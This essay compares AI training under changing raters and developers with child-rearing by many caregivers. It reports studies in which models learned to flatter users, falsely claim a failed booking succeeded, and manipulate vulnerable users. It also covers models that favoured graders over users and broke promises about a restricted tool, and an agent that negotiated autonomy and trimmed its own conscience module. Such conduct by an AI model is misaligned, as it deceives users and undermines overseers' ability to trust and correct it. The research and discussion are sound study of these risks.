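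Croeser and Eckersley want developers to accept the role of parents, and to learn from parents outside the conventional nuclear family, who often raise children very unlike themselves. Even a simple program can have parents in their sense, because developers watch what it does, change its data or design, and train it again. They also note that retraining a model may discard what it had learned before, whereas a child who learns a lesson remains the same person. They assume that a family can have several parents, but don't ask what happens when developers leave.

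### Parenting with less and less control

Mossakowski and Grass make the most detailed proposal. They think permanent human control of an AGI would eventually fail and might provoke it to rebel. In their alternative, "autonomy-supporting parenting", humans begin with strong guidance and gradually hand over decisions, starting in limited areas. Humans and the AI maintain their relationship through negotiation, and the aim is for the AI to make values its own instead of merely complying. In practice, developers would include the AI's preferences in its training rewards and negotiate documents like Claude's constitution with it.

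Anthropic asks Claude models to comment on their constitution and promises them more autonomy as trust grows. But for now it asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight. Putting oversight before autonomy is safer if a model's values may have gone wrong without anyone noticing, since a model with bad values could also negotiate for more freedom.

Mossakowski and Grass predict that AIs raised their way would be more stable, deceive less and cope better with new situations. They haven't tested this prediction by comparing such AIs with others. Their evidence is an AI system called Cade, which wrote to them after reading an earlier version of their paper. Cade consists of four cooperating agents, including one that acts as a conscience, and runs on a Claude model. At first, Cade needed its operator's approval for anything it did outside its own files. Over about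 three months, the two negotiated more freedom for Cade, until the operator mainly observed.

Cade keeps a log of occasions when Claude's training pushed it away from positions it had written down. In six of seven cases it abandoned its position without noticing at the time, and in one it noticed and kept its position. Mossakowski and Grass see the log as a possible measure of a strong self, but it could equally be evidence of how little the operator's parenting had changed Cade. Cade also reported cutting more than 500 lines from its conscience agent, and Mossakowski and Grass admit they can't tell whether Cade has made any values its own.

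Cade had one attentive operator for several months, which is closer to a continuous caregiver than most AI systems have. But the operator shaped only its files, instructions and habits, after writers, raters, developers and older models had already shaped its weights. Mossakowski and Grass expect their approach to work between a development team and a single deployed AI, and call its use by a whole company an open problem.

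## What would an AGI learn from shifting developers and users?

Research on children and animals suggests that an AGI that learns from people who keep changing might become distrustful or anxious, be equally friendly to everyone, get good at pleasing whoever is present, behave differently in different settings, or have strong shared norms but weak personal ties. Each prediction carries over only if the AGI has the mechanism that produces the effect in children or animals. The table gives the likely mechanism for each. "Today's models" are large language models, and "brain-like AGI" is the hypothetical machine Byrnes works on, which has innate social drives.

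| Prediction | Finding in children or animals | Likely mechanism | In today's models? | In a brain-like AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust or anxiety | Many kibbutz infants who slept communally were ambivalent towards their mothers | An innate need for a protective adult, and distress when that adult is unreliable | No sign of it | Only if programmers build in such a need |
| Equal friendliness to everyone | Children from institutions often approach strangers as readily as people they know | Little chance to learn wariness, or a habit that attention rewards | The reward, yes | Depends on its drives |
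| Skill at pleasing whoever is present | Hrdy's hypothesis that shared care favoured infants who could win over helpers | Selection or reward for whatever wins approval | Yes | Yes, if it has a drive for approval |
| Different conduct in different settings | A baby can be secure with one parent and insecure with the other | Separate expectations of each person or place | Yes, if it can tell the settings apart | Yes |
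| Strong shared norms, weak personal ties | Kibbutz children cooperated well but seemed less intimate | Adults who agree on values; closeness needs long relationships | Norms, yes; lasting ties, not without memory | Possible |

### Distrust and anxiety

A baby whose mother comes by day but not at night is distressed because it was born with a need for someone like her. A language model has no known need of this kind. It can write anxious sentences, but these are poor evidence that its treatment has made it anxious, because it was trained on millions of similar sentences.

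Inconsistent reward can affect what a model learns without being unpleasant. Suppose half the raters give a joke one point and the other half take one point off. If nothing in a request shows which kind of rater will judge the answer, the average is zero and training pushes the model neither way. If the request does show this, the model can learn to joke only with the raters who reward it. For young animals, though, inconsistency apparently can be unpleasant, since mouse pups that always had a mother still became more reactive when the mother changed every day.

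The closest thing to distrust in today's models may be their tendency to identify situations as tests. According to OpenAI, this tendency has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. But a model can learn to recognise artificial situations just by being exposed to many of them, so this is weak evidence that changing raters make a model distrustful.

The prediction is more plausible for a brain-like AGI. The two drives Byrnes has described, for sympathy and approval, wouldn't make a machine seek comfort from one familiar person. But a machine that wanted approval might find it unpleasant if each new developer disapproved of what the last one had praised.

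### The same manner with every user

A chatbot is usually as friendly to a new user as to one who has written to it every day for a year. This resembles the indiscriminate friendliness of children raised in institutions, but the cause is probably different. Some of those children may have missed the chance to learn to be wary of strangers. A chatbot is friendly because its developers chose examples and rewards that made it friendly, and because it often can't tell an old user from a new one.

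Chisholm's explanation for the children, that they stay friendly because it gets them attention, fits a chatbot better, since raters also reward a pleasant manner. Raters disagree about many things, and training combines their judgements in a way that favours answers most of them find acceptable.

A reward model learns to score answers from raters' choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters disagree and the data doesn't show who made each choice, the model ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule. In its usual form, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, and the option with the highest average wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, with raters comparing every pair of options equally often.

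Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank answer A over B over C, and 40 per cent rank B over C over A.

| Answer | Points from the 60 per cent | Points from the 40 per cent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |

Although 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B and 60 per cent prefer A to C, fitting the standard formula to their preferences gives B the highest score, about 0.3 above A's. The reward model therefore predicts that 58 per cent of raters prefer B to A, when only 40 per cent do.

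B wins because nobody ranks it last. The result also depends on C, even though C is nobody's favourite. If raters compared only A and B, A would win. The majority could also make A win by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 0.8 and leave A's at 1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of research that connects machine learning with voting theory, concludes that no method of learning from preferences is neutral, because each one amounts to a rule for combining people's wishes. It also cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that elections are an imperfect comparison. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a model can produce endless answers and changes during training.

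If raters disagree only through random error of the same kind for every answer, a reward model trained on their pooled ratings generally ranks answers by their average usefulness. Pooling can cause problems when some raters care much more than others, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly a rater feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to college, most of them from well-off families. Suppose information about grants for poor students is worth 20 points to the 20 per cent who need it and −1 point to each of the others, who find it irritating. Its average value is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1, or 3.2 points, but 80 per cent of the ratings go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. A parent with five children can see which one needs help, but a reward model can't tell which students need the grant information unless something in the request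 reveals it.

The prediction of equal friendliness therefore fits today's chatbots fairly well, but not because they lack close relationships. It may fail once a model can tell users apart and gains something by treating them differently.

### Pleasing whoever is present

Hrdy thinks that over many generations, natural selection strengthened the traits that helped children win people over. Preference feedback similarly strengthens whatever wins people over in a model, but within one training run. One result is sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

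In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of users, and gave it more recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering reply two points higher. If the main signal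 has 80 per cent of the weight and the ratings have 20 per cent, the honest reply wins by 0.8 − 0.4, or 0.4 points. If the main signal's weight falls to 60 per cent, the flattering reply wins by 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2 points.

OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Changing caregivers might matter here because a user who presses thumbs-up judges one reply and may never think about it again, whereas a parent who rewards a child's flattery has to live with the results for years.

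But a longer relationship doesn't reliably reduce sycophancy, since a model with more information about a user has more material for flattery. OpenAI also saw cases in which the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so in general.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. These testers spend a lot of time with each new model and know the company's written principles well, so they are closer to continuous caregivers than most of the people involved. OpenAI released the update anyway because its standard tests looked good and the users in a small trial liked it, a decision it later called wrong. The episode suggests that a few people who know a model well can notice problems that don't show up in many quick ratings. But it is one company's account of one update, and it can't show how much of the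 sycophancy came from user ratings.

Experiments can isolate that cause better. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes retraining Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, over several rounds. Other language models played the users, and their ratings of its replies were used to retrain it. In one setting, a user wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give poor ratings to replies that mentioned the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

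The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In another setting, it learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme.

The researchers in these experiments simulated the users and chose situations in which bad behaviour would earn good ratings. The results show what training on user feedback can teach, but they don't show how often this happens in commercial products. Together with the GPT-4o episode, they make this the best-supported of the five predictions.

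### When the grader and the user disagree

During much of training, a *grader*, usually an automated process, scores the model's work, so the approval of the person in the conversation isn't always what counts. A model may learn to do what it predicts the grader will reward instead of what users or developers want, which researchers call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because both motives lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

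In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two motives by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. One copy learned from thousands of invented documents that the grader liked one style of code and that users liked the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then leaned towards the style it believed the grader preferred, the model was putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'.

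Across 14 sets of coding tests, later versions of the models on average sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When a conflict didn't involve the grader, the models' preferences changed comparatively little during training. The models had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, not to authority in general.

The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but its task then turned out to be impossible to finish without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

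| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task, rather than honesty, roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by almost 70. Before it read any of the documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, so the larger change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. This made it behave honestly, but the behaviour depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. A child may similarly behave well only because the matron is strict, and stop when a more relaxed one takes over.

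To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of another model, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, their test correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they add that the late version's honesty also depended on the grader in a test about falsifying official reports. The o3 results come from one company's training run, and because that run included no safety training, they may not describe the model OpenAI released.

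They may not hold for other models either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, but the effect did not appear. So reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking, and we don't yet know which differences between the two models explain the different results.

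Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that similar motives are at least as plausible as wanting reward itself. If so, a test with questions only about graders could miss some of these motives.

### Why variety may favour reward-seeking

A child with ten caregivers could learn ten separate sets of rules, or learn how to find out what each new adult wants. With enough adults, the general skill saves a lot of effort. A similar argument applies to a model trained on many kinds of tasks.

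Suppose developers can give a model only 10,000 practice attempts, spread evenly across different kinds of task. With ten kinds, the model gets 1,000 attempts to learn the tricks specific to each, but with 1,000 kinds it gets only ten. It can still use all 10,000 attempts to practise working out what the grader rewards, however many kinds of task there are.

*Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model of this idea, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if training is varied enough. This result assumes that thinking about reward gives an advantage on average, and that the habit carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The author calls some of the assumptions unrealistic. One reader objected that varied training could equally favour harmless general skills such as arithmetic, which also carries over widely but has nothing to do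 with seeking reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a fuller framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Most arguments about how traits spread during training have been qualitative, and the team wants researchers to compare and test them with measurements. The team checked the framework on several models and training methods.

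Training can spread traits that nobody rewards if they tend to accompany traits that are rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a population. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average is Cov(w, z)/w̄, where z is the trait, w is how strongly selection favours each individual, and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident. Raters reward only accuracy, but the confident answers happen to be accurate more often, so training makes them 1.2 times as common and the rest 0.8 times as common. The covariance is 0.1 and w̄ is 1, so the share of confident answers rises by 10 percentage points, to 60 per cent. In a small simulation, traits linked to good performance became more common even though they were not part of the reward, while traits linked to poor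 performance became rarer.

The equation applies to marmosets as well as language models, so Hrdy's hypothesis is a better guide here than most findings about children. Selection and reinforcement learning need only variation in behaviour and something that favours some behaviours over others, so neither depends on the learner needing a particular caregiver. But these arguments concern variety in tasks and graders, and there is no direct evidence that having more human raters makes a model more likely to seek reward.

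### Different conduct in different settings

Unlike a baby, a language model usually can't remember how each person has treated it, but it can pick up clues from what people write.

In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, users told a chatbot about harmful things they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. Background notes implied that some users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users gave it good ratings when it encouraged them. Even when they made up only 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to identify them from these clues and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It also did so in versions of the experiment that didn't describe these users as gullible, as long as something else distinguished them.

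Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and encouragement raises their ratings by one point but lowers everyone else's by one point. Encouraging everyone would change the average rating by 0.02 − 0.98, or −0.96 points. Encouraging only the vulnerable users would raise it by 0.02 points, a tiny gain that was still enough for the model to learn to do this in training.

The model trained with users of whom 2 per cent were vulnerable scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. A developer who tried it would probably have found it sensible, much as a parent may not know how a child behaves at nursery. Adding safety examples to the training didn't help much, even when they made up three-quarters of it.

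Users are easier to exploit this way than paid raters, because a model generally has no information about the rater who will judge its answer and so can learn only tricks that work on raters on average. Keeping raters anonymous therefore gives some protection against manipulation, but it also prevents the reward model from learning why raters disagree.

A model may also treat a test differently from ordinary work. Højmark and colleagues describe a late version of o3 that was asked for a random odd number and answered 4 after stray text suggested that a grader would reward even numbers. Other models recognised a conflict between the grader and the user as a test, and chose the user's preference. One of them reasoned that graders would reward this choice, though a person who saw only its answer would have taken it for loyalty to the user.

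However, Williams and colleagues found that harmful habits a model learned in one setting often spread to others, as Askell and colleagues at Anthropic would expect. This is compatible with the targeting of vulnerable users, because a model can learn separate habits where it can tell settings apart and the rewards differ, and still carry habits into new settings. Harris's claim that what children learn at home mostly stays there is therefore only partly true of models.

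This prediction holds up well and should also apply to a brain-like AGI. A machine that recognised people and remembered them for years could adapt to each one much more precisely.

### Shared norms without personal ties

A language model could easily end up cooperative but reserved, much like the kibbutz children. Its developers can write down one set of norms and train it on them repeatedly, while most users talk to it for only a few minutes.

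There is good evidence that training can teach norms that apply widely. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained OpenAI models on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training hadn't covered, and the improvement persisted when people tried to make them misbehave.

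*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models, targeting traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction. Training GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, each with 16 attempts at 32 prompts (51,200 attempts in all), reproduced the main results. Two other models improved much less, perhaps because the training examples weren't good enough to teach them anything or because they had less room to improve. So a fairly small amount of consistent training can teach broad norms, though not equally well to every model.

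Good test scores also don't show why a model behaves well. It could be seeking the grader's approval, just as a kibbutz child could recite the collective's values without sharing them. Resistance to pressure is better evidence that a model has adopted a norm, but Højmark and colleagues' honesty test shows that a model's good behaviour can depend heavily on what it infers the grader rewards.

Written norms are not enough if the rewards conflict with them. OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o even though its Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Separate groups of raters can also train a model toward different behavior. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by the answers' helpfulness and half by their harmlessness. They trained three reward models, then tested each one on pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick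 a chatbot into doing harm.

| Ratings used in training | How often the reward model preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The reward model trained only on harmlessness was no better than chance at recognising a helpful answer. The one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was useful but still scored the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time, because its training didn't specify which standard should take priority when the two conflicted. The researchers then trained another kind of reward model to estimate a range of scores for each answer, and judged answers by the bottom of that range. This reduced the rate of favouring harmful answers to 13.4 per cent, with an accuracy of 66.2 per cent. An answer that one group of raters would love and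 another would hate has a very low score at the bottom of its range, so this method penalises answers that divide raters.

An AGI could realistically learn strong shared norms from changing developers, provided that the developers coordinate their rewards as well as their documents. Today's models mostly lack the memory to form personal ties, so weak ties are unsurprising. Weak ties would be more interesting in a brain-like AGI, which might remember its teachers and still care more about its principles than about any of them.

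### How far does the comparison with children go?

One argument against the comparison is that nearly everything that goes wrong for a child in an orphanage involves a need for attachment, which a language model isn't known to have. A model also doesn't lose what a departing teacher taught it. A nurse who resigns takes her knowledge of a baby with her, but a rater's ratings stay in the dataset after the rater leaves, as do the model's weights and written norms.

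The number of raters may not matter by itself. Suppose developers train two copies of a model, one on 10,000 judgements from a single rater and the other on 10,000 judgements from 500 raters. If the judgements are identical and the training is otherwise the same, the copies will be identical too, because standard training doesn't use the raters' names. A child raised by 500 nurses, however, would have met more people than a child raised by one, even if the care were identical. For a model, the number of raters matters only because different raters judge differently, so coordinating them is much more important than how many there are.

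Staff turnover can affect an AGI in the same way, because new staff may reward different things or interpret a document differently. A company could prevent much of this by keeping its standards constant, even if every employee changed. A baby home can't use constant standards to prevent the effects of turnover on a baby that has become attached to a nurse.

The argument for the comparison is that inconsistent reward teaches any learner something, whether or not the learner can suffer from it. A model that can't tell its judges apart learns a compromise among them, while one that can may learn to behave differently for each. If it meets enough judges, it may learn to work out what each new one wants. Children probably do all of this too, which is why the three predictions that depend on reward (pleasing whoever controls it, behaving differently in different settings, and learning shared norms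 when the rewards agree) hold up much better for today's models than the two that depend on attachment.

More of the research on children would apply to a brain-like AGI, because it could recognise its caregivers and keep learning from them. But as Byrnes argues, its upbringing could work like a child's only if it started with suitable drives. If programmers gave it a need for particular people, they would also have to make sure those people stayed.
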